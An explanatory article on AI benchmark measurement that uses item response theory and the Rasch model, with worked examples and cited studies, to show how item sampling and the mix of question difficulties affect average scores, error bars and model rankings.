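# Why average benchmark scores depend on which questions are sampled, and how latent-trait estimates correct for it

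## Benchmark scores, question difficulty and ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that evaluators use to measure and compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item. An item may be a multiple-choice chemistry question, a programming problem, or a multi-step computer task. Under the simplest marking rule, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A model's average score, or accuracy, is then the share of items it answers correctly. Its average over every item in the benchmark is its full-benchmark score.

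A model's average score depends on both its ability and the difficulty of the items in the sample. A score of 60% on hard items may be a better performance than 80% on easy ones, but evaluators can't tell from the percentages alone. Item response theory (IRT), or latent-trait theory, is a family of statistical models from educational testing that treats ability and difficulty separately. Evaluators first use the answers of many models to estimate how difficult each item is. They then estimate each model's ability, adjusting for the difficulty of the items it answered.

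The raw material is a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter in a textbook on AI measurement, gives the sizes of several dozen. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. The one for SWE-bench Verified, whose items are reported faults in real software, has 134 rows and 500 columns. A row there stands for a model together with its scaffold (the program that lets the model use tools and retry), so the score belongs to the pair. An invented matrix with two models and six items is enough to show the problem:

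| | Item 1 (easy) | Item 2 (easy) | Item 3 (easy) | Item 4 (hard) | Item 5 (hard) | Item 6 (hard) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67% |

Model A has the higher full-benchmark score. Whether it also comes out ahead on three items depends on which three each model answers.

### Why models often answer only part of a benchmark

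The most obvious reason is money. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a suite of benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions. A model may need anywhere from hours to weeks to answer them all, and using a strong language model to mark the answers can cost thousands of dollars. Agents cost even more per item because they act over many steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, one pass by each of three frontier models cost $715 to $935 on SWE-bench Verified and $641 to $2,270 on SWE-bench Multimodal. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. None of these sums is large for a big company, but a team tuning an agent pays again after every change,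 perhaps dozens of times.

Some gaps in the results arise for reasons other than thrift. Hospitals cannot share patient data, so a model tested at one hospital may never be tested on another's questions. Published questions leak into training data and inflate scores, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withholds from developers the test data for the evaluation programme it launched in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026). Other evaluators keep adding new questions. LiveCodeBench, which takes its problems from current programming contests, had 1,055 problems when the Stanford AIMS Lab described it, but older models had answered only the 713 or 880 available when they were tested. The matrix of results for 72 models was 88.8% full. Other results are simply missing, including many in the HELM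 data that Truong and colleagues used.

### Three ways of handing out the questions

What an average over a subset is worth depends on how the subset came about.

Suppose that all models answer the same subset. If A and B both answer items 1, 2 and 4, A scores 100% and B 67%. On items 1, 2 and 3, both would have scored 100%. A shared subset can therefore miss a real difference, but it cannot give one model an easier test than the other. In that sense the average is fair for ranking, and Truong and colleagues accept such comparisons as valid. IRT changes little in this case. In a shorter account of the same work, Truong and colleagues compare abilities with average scores on Civil Comments, one of the HELM datasets, and find a correlation of 0.99 and the same ranking of models. They used the Rasch model, the simplest IRT model, in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty.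 The rankings had to match, because Rasch abilities always rank models that answer the same items by the number they get right.

Comparing models on a shared subset of items establishes which did better on those items, but not necessarily which would do better on another selection. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, consider two models that do equally well on easy items and differ on hard ones. Their scores are nearly level on a test made up mostly of easy items and further apart on a test with more hard items. If each model is better in a different range of difficulty, their ranking can also change with the mix of items.

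Now suppose that each model answers its own random subset. A might draw items 2, 5 and 6 and score 67%, while B draws items 1, 3 and 5 and scores 100%. This order is wrong by chance. Another draw could as easily favour A, and over many draws neither model gets easier items on average. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, states that when results are missing, the average remains unbiased as long as the missingness is unrelated to item difficulty. The comparison is noisier than on a shared subset because part of the difference between the two scores now comes from the different items drawn, but larger subsets reduce that noise. Difficulty can also vary by chance when nobody samples the items. In slides for a talk, Truong and colleagues describe two web-browsing agents of identical ability that face tasks of different difficulty because the web environment varies from run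 to run.

A different problem arises when models answer subsets that differ systematically in difficulty. If A answers the three hard items and B the three easy ones, A scores 67% and B scores 100%. Giving A more hard items and B more easy ones would make each score more precise, but the scores would still not be comparable.

Suppose one hospital is a specialist centre that writes its questions from rare and complicated cases, and another is a general clinic that writes its own from routine ones. A model tested at the centre may well be better than a rival tested at the clinic, even if it scores lower. Neither hospital can share its data, so nobody can test both models on the same questions. Kang simulated a similar problem with ten drugs at six hospitals, whose patients ranged from mild to severe cases. One drug ranked ninth by its true effect but sixth by its average result, because it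 was given only at hospitals with easy patients. In a similar simulation of eight security products, some faced mostly simple attacks and others mostly sophisticated ones. The rank correlation between average and true quality was 0.81, compared with 1.00 in a simulation where every system took every test. IRT recovered the true order almost perfectly throughout, but this is weak evidence for IRT, because Kang generated the data from the same kind of IRT model that the analysis then fitted. The finding that averages are distorted applies more readily to real evaluations, because it requires only that some items are harder than others and that some systems are seldom tested on the harder ones.

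Security testing produces the same imbalance on purpose, because testers trying to make a model misbehave use cleverer attacks when simple ones fail. Truong and colleagues note that attack success rates are then no longer comparable between models. Robust models face harder attacks than weak models do, so the rate at which they resist attacks falls towards that of weak models.

### Ability and difficulty in plain words

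In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) explain ability and difficulty using two quiz players: Ken, who is good at trivia, and Burt, who is not. Their ability can't be observed directly, so it has to be inferred from their answers. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the further a player's ability is above a question's difficulty, the more likely the player is to answer correctly. Ignoring guessing, a question's difficulty is the ability at which a player has an even chance of getting it right.

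Sun and colleagues argue that an item's difficulty should be judged by which models fail it as well as by the share that fail. If half of a group of weak models miss one item and half of a group of strong models miss another, the failure rates are equal, but the second item is harder. The failure rate therefore depends on the models tested as well as on the question. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which presents a longer publication on statistical models for evaluation, estimated difficulties for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from the answers of 22 language models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

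Ability, likewise, is a summary of a model's results and need not correspond to any single faculty inside the model. Evaluators assume that one number can summarise those results, and data may contradict that assumption. They can build an item bank by calibrating a set of items, that is, estimating the items' difficulties from the answers of many models. If the assumption holds, any selection from the bank should give a new model the same ability estimate, apart from random error. This property is called invariance, and the averages that the hospitals and the security testers compare lack it.

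Even with this correction, item difficulties are comparable only if the items are linked in some way. If no model has answered questions from both hospitals, we cannot tell from the answers alone whether one hospital's questions are harder or the models tested on them are weaker. This is why Kang adds that stable estimates require enough overlap between systems and items. Similarly, if nobody has tried a new attack on another model, its difficulty is unknown until someone tries it on one or predicts the difficulty by other means.

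### Two goals that are easy to confuse

An evaluator who scores a model on part of a benchmark may want to estimate one of two things. The first is the full-benchmark score, which is the average the model would have got on all the items. Evaluators can find this number by running the whole benchmark, and can then check any estimate against it. The plain average over a random subset of items is an unbiased estimate of the full score and requires no theory of ability.

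The second goal is to estimate an ability that carries over to new questions. Even a complete run of the benchmark doesn't measure this ability directly, so it has to be inferred using a statistical model of how answers come about. The estimate is tested by whether it predicts success on items the evaluated model has not yet answered. The two goals are connected, since an ability and the difficulties of all the items together yield a predicted full-benchmark score. But a method may achieve one goal without the other. For example, a hundred well-chosen items might closely reproduce a benchmark's full score but be of little use for questions from other sources.

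NIST makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the added uncertainty from which questions were chosen for the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is still a percentage that depends on how difficult the questions in that universe are, whereas ability is meant not to depend on their difficulty. Truong and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that one can read a model's ability as its expected share of correct answers across the domain. In their statistical model, ability can take any positive or negative value, and it can be converted to a share only after someone specifies a set of items.

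The full-benchmark score also depends on the benchmark's mix of question difficulties. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and compared each with an even spread from easiest to hardest. For ten of them, the items would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. A benchmark need not be even, and Sun and colleagues defend the even spread only as a default for evaluators with no better idea of what they want to weight. But a method that predicts the full score perfectly reproduces whatever emphasis the benchmark's makers happened to give to easier or harder questions.

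### From examination statistics to language models

The older approach to testing, classical test theory, works with total scores and goes back to Francis Edgeworth's work on examinations in 1888 and Charles Spearman's on correlation in 1904. Sijtsma and Junker (2006) explain in *Item Response Theory* that it treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error, where the true score is the average a person would reach over endless repetitions of the same test. The true score therefore belongs to one particular test, and scores on two tests are comparable only if the tests are equally difficult. In 1952 the American psychometrician Frederic Lord analyzed single items instead, using a curve for each one to relate the chance of a right answer to an unobserved trait. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler model in 1960, in which items differ only in difficulty.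 In the late 1950s and the 1960s, Allan Birnbaum worked out the logistic versions now in common use, which reached a wide readership through Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook.

Language researchers took up the idea half a century later. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) lists a 2013 study that ranked translation systems with IRT. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) calibrated pairs of sentences, in which one sentence may follow from or contradict the other, on the answers of nearly a thousand people per item. It then scored a neural network on an easier and a harder set. On contradictions, the network's accuracy fell from 87.9% on the easier set to 78.9% on the harder one, while its ability, in standard deviations above the average person, was 1.54 and 1.78. This is one system, and the accuracies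 cover some items that the ability scales left out, so the result illustrates invariance more than it proves it. In 2019, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues calibrated items on the answers of models instead of people. Two years later, Rodriguez and colleagues applied IRT to the whole leaderboard of the reading test SQuAD 2.0, with 161 systems and 11,873 items. They drew pairs of separate samples of items and ranked the systems on each. The two IRT rankings agreed with each other better than the two accuracy rankings did, especially when the samples were small. Because all systems answered the same items in each sample, a Rasch model would have ranked them exactly as accuracy does. The gain came from a richer model, which also estimates how sharply each item separates strong systems from weak ones and how likely the item is to have no valid answer.

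## Theory: how an average changes with the questions drawn

The average over a random subset of items is an unbiased estimate of the full-benchmark score. Every item appears in the same share of the possible subsets, so the mean of the subset averages equals the full score. In the six-item matrix above, Model A fails only item 6. Of the twenty ways to choose three items, ten include item 6 and give A 67%, and the other ten give A 100%. These twenty scores average 83%, which is A's full score, although no single subset gives A that score.

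In practice the evaluator makes only one draw, so it matters how far a single result is likely to fall from the full score.

### Variance between items and within them

Let p be the chance that a model answers a particular item correctly, and let m be the average of p over the whole bank. A mark of 1 or 0 differs from m for two reasons. The item may be easier or harder than average, so that p differs from m, and the model may have good or bad luck, so that the mark differs from p. The variance of the marks is their average squared distance from m. Squaring (mark − p) + (p − m) gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages zero because luck on any given item averages zero. For a single item, the luck has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks to nothing as p approaches 0 or 1. Averaging n independently drawn marks divides the total by n:

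Variance of the average = (1/n) × [variance of p between items + mean of p(1 − p) within items]

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases much of his advice on reporting benchmark results on this decomposition.

Suppose a model has p = 0.9 on half the items in a bank and p = 0.3 on the other half. The average m is 0.6, and every p lies 0.3 away from it, so the variance between items is 0.09. The variance within items is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easy half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the hard half, with a mean of 0.15. The total variance is therefore 0.24, and the average over 50 items has a variance of 0.24 / 50 = 0.0048. The standard error is the square root of this, 6.9 percentage points, and about two draws in three give an average within that distance of 60%.

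The mix of difficulties accounts for 0.09 of the 0.24 variance, or 37.5%. A draw of 50 items contains 25 easy ones on average, but the number typically varies by three or four. Replacing a hard item with an easy one raises the expected score by 1.2 points, so a draw with 30 easy items has an expected score of 66%.

When marks are 0 or 1, the total variance is m(1 − m), here 0.6 × 0.4, whatever the spread of difficulties. A bank in which every item had p = 0.6 would give the same standard error of 6.9 points. The evaluator can therefore estimate the standard error from the score and n alone.

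There are different ways to reduce each part of the error without adding items. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers reduces only the within-item part. With ten answers per item, the standard error in the example falls to 4.6 points, and more repeats cannot bring it below 4.2. In a case Miller works through, where p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. Drawing exactly 25 easy and 25 hard items instead removes the between-item part, leaving a standard error of 5.5 points. Latent-trait methods also remove the between-item part, by accounting for the difficulty of the items drawn.

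These figures assume a bank much larger than the subset. If the benchmark has 500 items and the evaluator wants only the score from one complete run, a random 50 items give a standard error of 6.6 points, and the error falls to zero when the subset includes all 500. Miller treats the benchmark as a random sample from an unseen population of questions, so even a complete run has a standard error. NIST calls accuracy on the fixed benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider population "generalized accuracy". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also prefers to treat most benchmarks as samples, except in cases like a driving-theory test with published questions. The aim there is to know those specific questions, so the choice of questions adds no error.

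The formula also requires the questions to be drawn independently. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a hard passage makes all of its questions harder. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when accounting for shared passages.

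### Models that always give the same answer

For a model whose answers vary from run to run, p is the share of runs in which it gets the item right. A model that always gives the same answer has a p of 1 or 0 on every item. If such a model gets 60% of the bank right, all of the variance, 0.24, is between items rather than within them.

To keep the earlier split, we have to define p as the model's success rate across items of similar difficulty. The model gets nine in ten of the easy items right and three in ten of the hard ones. The variance of 0.15 then comes from which of several equally difficult items the evaluator drew. IRT can cover such models only under this definition, because its curves give probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The standard error is 6.9 points under either definition, but asking the same questions again no longer reduces it.

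Wang gives an example without any randomness in the answers. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. A different 100 questions from the same source would typically change either count by about five, so the lead of two is little evidence that the second model is better.

Evaluators can shift variance between luck in the answers and the choice of questions by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. In a true-or-false test with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero rounds every p to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang measured a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Luck in the answers contributed more variance at a temperature of 0.8, and the choice of questions contributed more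 at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

### Shared and separate subsets

Comparing two models is noisier when each answers a separate random subset of questions than when both answer the same subset. The variance of the difference between their average scores, computed for each design, measures how much noisier it is.

On separate random subsets, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances. On a shared subset, the evaluator subtracts twice the covariance, which measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same items:

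Separate subsets: (variance of A's marks + variance of B's marks) / n

Shared subset: (variance of A's marks + variance of B's marks − 2 × covariance) / n

Suppose two models' marks each have a variance of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 0.12. With 50 items per model, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 9.8 points if they answer separate subsets and 6.9 points if they answer the same one. Separate subsets would need 100 items per model to match the precision of 50 shared items.

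In the bank with p = 0.9 and p = 0.3, if both models have those chances and their luck is independent, the covariance equals the between-item variance of 0.09, and the correlation is 0.375. A correlation of 0.5 requires finer agreement, for instance because some items in the hard half are harder than others for both models. Real models seem to agree about that closely. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference on shared items was about equal to the variance of one model's marks, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 when the two models have equal variances.

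| Standard error of the difference, in points | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subsets | 9.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Shared subset, correlation 0.375 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Shared subset, correlation 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Educational testers reached the same result through generalizability theory, which divides the variance of test scores among its sources. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) separates absolute error, which is error in a person's score, from relative error, which is error in their standing among others who took the same test. Anything that makes the test easier for everyone affects only the absolute error. Likewise, the formula in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) for comparing AI systems on the same items has no term for overall item difficulty.

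Giving every test taker the same subset does not cancel interactions, in which an item is unusually easy or hard for one particular test taker. Interactions can account for more of the variance than item difficulty does. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, reports that on a reading scale in PISA, the international survey of school students, item difficulty accounted for 18% to 25% of the variance in five countries, and interactions between students and items for 50% to 61%. Some of the interaction share is probably luck, because each student answered each item only once, so a chance slip can't be distinguished from a lasting weakness.

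Two studies of language models give different estimates of how much luck matters, but their results appear compatible because they measure it differently. Wang finds that when systems are compared on the same questions, luck usually contributes more error than the choice of questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from luck. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of variance to repeated runs, and much more to question difficulty and to interactions of systems with questions and benchmarks. That 1% appears to cover only shifts that affect a whole run. Changes in the answers to single questions, which Wang counts as luck, would fall into the quarter of the variance that *ReasonBENCH* leaves unexplained.

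If luck accounts for most of the variation in scores, giving models the same questions and averaging repeated answers work well together. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. If two models answer separate questions, their scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Using the same questions lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

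Miller also gives a formula for planning how many questions to use. To detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs about 7.85 × variance / 0.03² questions, where "variance" is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on one item. The example with a correlation of 0.5 requires about 2,100 shared items, or 4,200 for each model on separate subsets. In an illustration that leaves out random variation in each model's answers, Miller gets 969 questions by mistakenly using 1/9 for the variance of the difference. The stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12 and about 727 questions.

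### Error bars on small subsets

Evaluators commonly take the range within 1.96 standard errors of the score as a 95% interval. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time.

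The method fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval (1927), which is as easy to compute, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for a single model's score, along with Bayesian intervals that start by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For comparing two models on few questions, they recommend Bayesian intervals, whether or not both models answered the same questions. Miller's simpler intervals remain adequate for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions.

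### Differences in difficulty that more questions do not cure

All these error bars assume that questions are drawn at random. If 70% of a subset instead comes from the easy half of the example bank, the model's expected score rises from 60% to 72%. Increasing the subset from 50 questions to 5,000 cuts the standard error from 5.0 points to 0.5 but does not reduce the 12-point excess. Two models with the same chance of answering each question correctly will score about 24 points apart if one answers a subset that is 70% easy and the other answers a separate subset that is 70% hard.

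On a shared subset, the excess is the same for both of these models, so it cancels when they are compared. It may not cancel if one model is better on easy items and the other on hard ones. Suppose Model C answers 90% of easy items and 30% of hard items correctly, while Model D answers 80% and 45%. On an even mix, D leads 62.5% to 60%. On a mix with 70% easy items, C leads 72% to 69.5%. The order reverses once easy items make up more than 60% of the test.

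Sun and colleagues prove a general limit on such distortions. They place items on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and treat a benchmark as a distribution over that scale, in which each of the n items carries a weight of 1/n. They compare it with a target distribution, which is the mix of difficulties that the evaluator actually cares about. Let W be the average distance that the weight would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. Then:

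|gap on the benchmark − gap on the target| ≤ L × W

Each piece of weight moves from its place in the benchmark to its place in the target. This changes the gap between the models by at most L times the distance moved, and averaging over all the pieces gives the bound. So if one model leads on the target by more than L × W, it also leads on the benchmark.

If the easy items in the example are at 0.25 on the scale and the hard ones at 0.75, the gap changes from 10 points in C's favour to 15 in D's over half the scale, so L is 0.5. Turning the 70:30 mix into an even one moves a fifth of the weight by half the scale, so W is 0.1. The bound is 5 points, which equals the change in the gap from D ahead by 2.5 to C ahead by 2.5. A lead smaller than the bound can reverse but does not have to. A subset with 70% hard items is equally far from the even mix, but D's lead grows to 7.5 points.

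For scores based on a limited number of answers, Sun and colleagues add a second term to account for luck. With 500 items, this term is 4.3 points at 95% confidence with eight answers to each item and 1.4 points with eighty. The term L × W stays the same however many answers the evaluator collects. Anand identifies a similar error in benchmarks that use a single language model as judge. If that judge rates a particular system higher or lower than other judges would, adding items does not average the effect away.

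W is the average shift when the target is an even spread of difficulty. Sun and colleagues calculated it for the 25 benchmarks mentioned earlier, and it was at least 0.10 for ten of them. The table shows some benchmarks from each end of the range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Items | Distance from an even spread (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Science | 4,241 | 0.178 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 | 0.164 |
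| MedQA | Medicine | 1,273 | 0.157 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 164 | 0.148 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 198 | 0.080 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Mini) | Software faults | 50 | 0.053 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Agent tasks | 45 | 0.036 |

The largest of the 25 benchmarks is the furthest from an even spread, so having more questions doesn't guarantee an even spread. Taking random subsets doesn't make the spread more even either, since the full MATH-500 has a W of 0.164 and random subsets of it averaged 0.165. If L were 0.5 for a pair of models, the mismatch could distort the gap between them on MATH-500 by up to 8.2 points.

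The cut-off of 0.10 is not sharp, since uncertainty in the estimated difficulties typically shifts these values by about 0.011 and one logic benchmark has a value of 0.099. Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark separately, so that its easiest item is at 0 and its hardest at 1. A single extremely hard item can therefore push all the others towards the easy end.

Sun and colleagues defend an even spread of difficulties as the default with a worst-case argument. If we know the average gap between two models over the whole scale but not where it arises, any uneven spread might put most of its weight where the gap is small or reversed. Only the even spread guarantees that the measured gap equals the average. A company choosing a model for its help desk should instead want the mix of difficulties found in its customers' questions. Evenness also depends on the scale, since stretching the hard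 end would require more hard items.

Some evidence suggests that the mix affects rankings in practice. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to bring each closer to an even spread, then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, whereas removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, which rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight did not improve. The uneven mix therefore did little harm to the ranking for most of these benchmarks.

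An evaluator who knows the difficulties can also correct the mix after the test. In the subset with 70% easy items, averaging the easy and hard results separately and then weighting the two averages equally brings the expected score back to 60%. This works only if the model has answered some items of each kind. If it has answered only hard ones, the evaluator must assume how p changes with difficulty to estimate its score on easy ones. An IRT model provides such an assumption.

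## Theory: estimating ability from calibrated difficulties

The Rasch model makes that assumption with a single curve. For a model of ability θ and an item of difficulty b, the chance p of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units higher and 95% at three. When ability is one, two or three units below difficulty, the chance is 27%, 12% or 5%, respectively.

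The unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and under this formula their logarithm is θ − b. The zero of the scale is arbitrary because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the difference, and so every prediction, unchanged. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, evaluators of AI typically put zero at the average of the models used for calibration. The size of the unit can vary too. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply the difference by 1.702. This practice dates from when psychometricians worked with the normal curve. *Some Latent Trait Models*, Birnbaum's chapter in the 1968 textbook, notes that a factor of 1.7 brings the logistic curve within 0.01 of the normal curve everywhere. An ability of 1.2 in one publication may therefore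 not mean the same as 1.2 in another.

For now, suppose that the difficulties are known, because evaluators have already estimated them from the answers of other models.

### From right answers to an ability

The usual estimate is the ability under which the observed answers are most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over the items:

sum of [mark × (θ − b) − log(1 + exp(θ − b))]

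Its slope with respect to θ is the sum of (mark − p), and at the maximum the slope is zero. So the estimate is the θ that solves

number of correct answers = sum of p over the items answered

The evaluator raises θ if the model got more items right than the trial value predicts, and lowers it if the model got fewer right. The right-hand side always increases with θ, so the equation has at most one solution.

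Suppose two forms of a test have 50 items each. The easy form has ten items at each of the difficulties −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0, and the hard form has ten at each of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A model gets 40 right on the easy form and 20 on the hard one. On the easy form, an ability of 0 predicts 35.5 correct answers, which is too few, and an ability of 1 predicts 43.1, which is too many. An ability of 0.5 predicts 39.8, and 0.53 predicts 40.0. The same search on the hard form gives an ability of 0.55.

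| Easy form: difficulty | Predicted right out of ten at θ = 0.53 | Hard form: difficulty | Predicted right out of ten at θ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| −1.5 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| −1 | 8.2 | 1 | 3.9 |
| −0.5 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Total | 40.0 | Total | 20.0 |

Scores of 80% and 40% thus give practically the same ability estimate. Livingston's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* describes how computer-based exams use this. Fifty or more people can take a test at once, each with a different random set of items, and their scores still account for the difficulty of the items they received.

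The search need not be very exact. *ZPD Detector* (2026), which matches training data to a language model's current ability, solves this equation by repeatedly halving an interval. One of its stopping rules ends the search when the predicted and actual numbers of correct answers differ by at most one. On the easy form, a difference of one correct answer changes the ability estimate by about 0.13.

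That is small beside the error due to luck, which the formula for p also gives. The number of correct answers has a variance equal to the sum of p(1 − p). The predicted number rises with θ at a rate that happens to be the same sum. Dividing the typical error in the count by that rate gives

standard error of θ = 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p))

On the easy form the sum is 7.44. The number of correct answers typically differs from its expected value by √7.44 = 2.7, and the expected number rises by 7.44 per logit of ability, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 2.7 / 7.44 = 0.37 logits. On the hard form the sum is 10.74 and the standard error is 0.31. The two estimates in the example agree closely because the scores were chosen to make them agree. With random variation in the answers, they would typically differ by about half a logit.

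The hard form is more precise for this model because more of its items have difficulties near the model's ability. An item contributes the most information, 0.25, when p is 0.5. Under the Rasch model, the smallest standard error that fifty items can give is 0.28, which they reach when every item's difficulty equals the model's ability. Quadrupling the number of items while keeping the same mix of difficulties halves the standard error.

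### From an ability back to a score

Few people outside testing can interpret an ability of 0.53. To convert it to a percentage, the evaluator chooses a set of items, computes p for each and takes the average. The set may be the full benchmark, another benchmark on the same scale, or items with the mix of difficulties a company expects from its customers.

The ability estimated from the easy form predicts 19.9 correct answers on the hard form, and the model got 20. For a bank with half its items at difficulty −1 and half at 3, the same ability gives an 82% chance of a correct answer on the easier items and 8% on the harder ones, for an expected score of 45%. The standard error of the expected score is the standard error of θ times the average of p(1 − p) over the chosen items. For the hard form, this is 0.37 × 0.21, or about 8 percentage points.

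*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, shows what can happen without the conversion. Its selection rule, based on the Rasch model, favoured items with a difficulty near zero. Most items on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, are easier than that, so raw accuracy was about six points lower on the selected items than on the full benchmark. With a selection based on the 2PL model (described below), it was eight points higher. Both selections were informative about ability, but a plain average over the selected items was a poor estimate of accuracy on the full benchmark.

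### Why difficulty cancels

The odds that a model answers an item correctly are exp(θ − b). For two models facing the same item, the ratio of their odds is

exp(θ₁ − b) / exp(θ₂ − b) = exp(θ₁ − θ₂)

and b has gone. Suppose that the abilities are 0.5 and −0.5. On an item of difficulty 0 the chances are 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points. On an item of difficulty 2 they are 18% and 8%, a gap of only 11 points. But the stronger model's odds are 2.72 times the weaker one's on both. The gap in percentage points depends on the item and the odds ratio does not.

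Two models that answered the same items can therefore be compared even without knowing the difficulties. Of the items that exactly one model got right, the stronger model's share should be 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂))), or 73% for a difference of one logit, however hard the items are. If the models answered separate sets of items, the evaluator has to know the difficulties.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) applies the cancellation to language models answering the same questions in several languages. It gives each model a separate ability in each language and assumes that a question is equally difficult in every translation, so comparisons between languages do not depend on question difficulty. If that assumption fails, for example because a clumsy translation makes questions harder, the extra difficulty will look like lower ability in that language.

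### Why the total score is enough

The estimating equation uses only the number of correct answers, not which items they were. Under the Rasch model, this loses no information about ability.

To see why, write down the chance of a whole pattern of marks. Local independence means that, once ability is fixed, success on one item says nothing about success on another, so the chances for the single items can be multiplied. A right answer contributes exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)) and a wrong one 1 / (1 + exp(θ − b)). If S is the number of right answers, the product is

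exp(θ × S − sum of b over the items answered correctly) / product of (1 + exp(θ − b)) over all items

The denominator is the same for every pattern. Dividing a pattern's probability by the total probability of all patterns with the same S gives its probability given S. Both probabilities contain the factor exp(θ × S) and the original denominator, so these cancel and the result doesn't depend on θ. Given S, a weak model and a strong one are therefore equally likely to produce any particular pattern, so the pattern doesn't help tell them apart. Statisticians call S a sufficient statistic for θ.

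With two items, at difficulties 0 and 2, a model that gets exactly one right gets the easier one right 88% of the time, whatever its ability.

Counterintuitively, models with the same score on the same form receive the same ability estimate, even if they solved different items. Suppose one model earns its 20 points on the hard form by solving the twenty easiest items, and another by solving the twenty hardest. Both receive an ability of 0.55, although the second pattern is extremely improbable under the Rasch model and should lead an evaluator who saw it to suspect the answer key or the Rasch model's assumptions.

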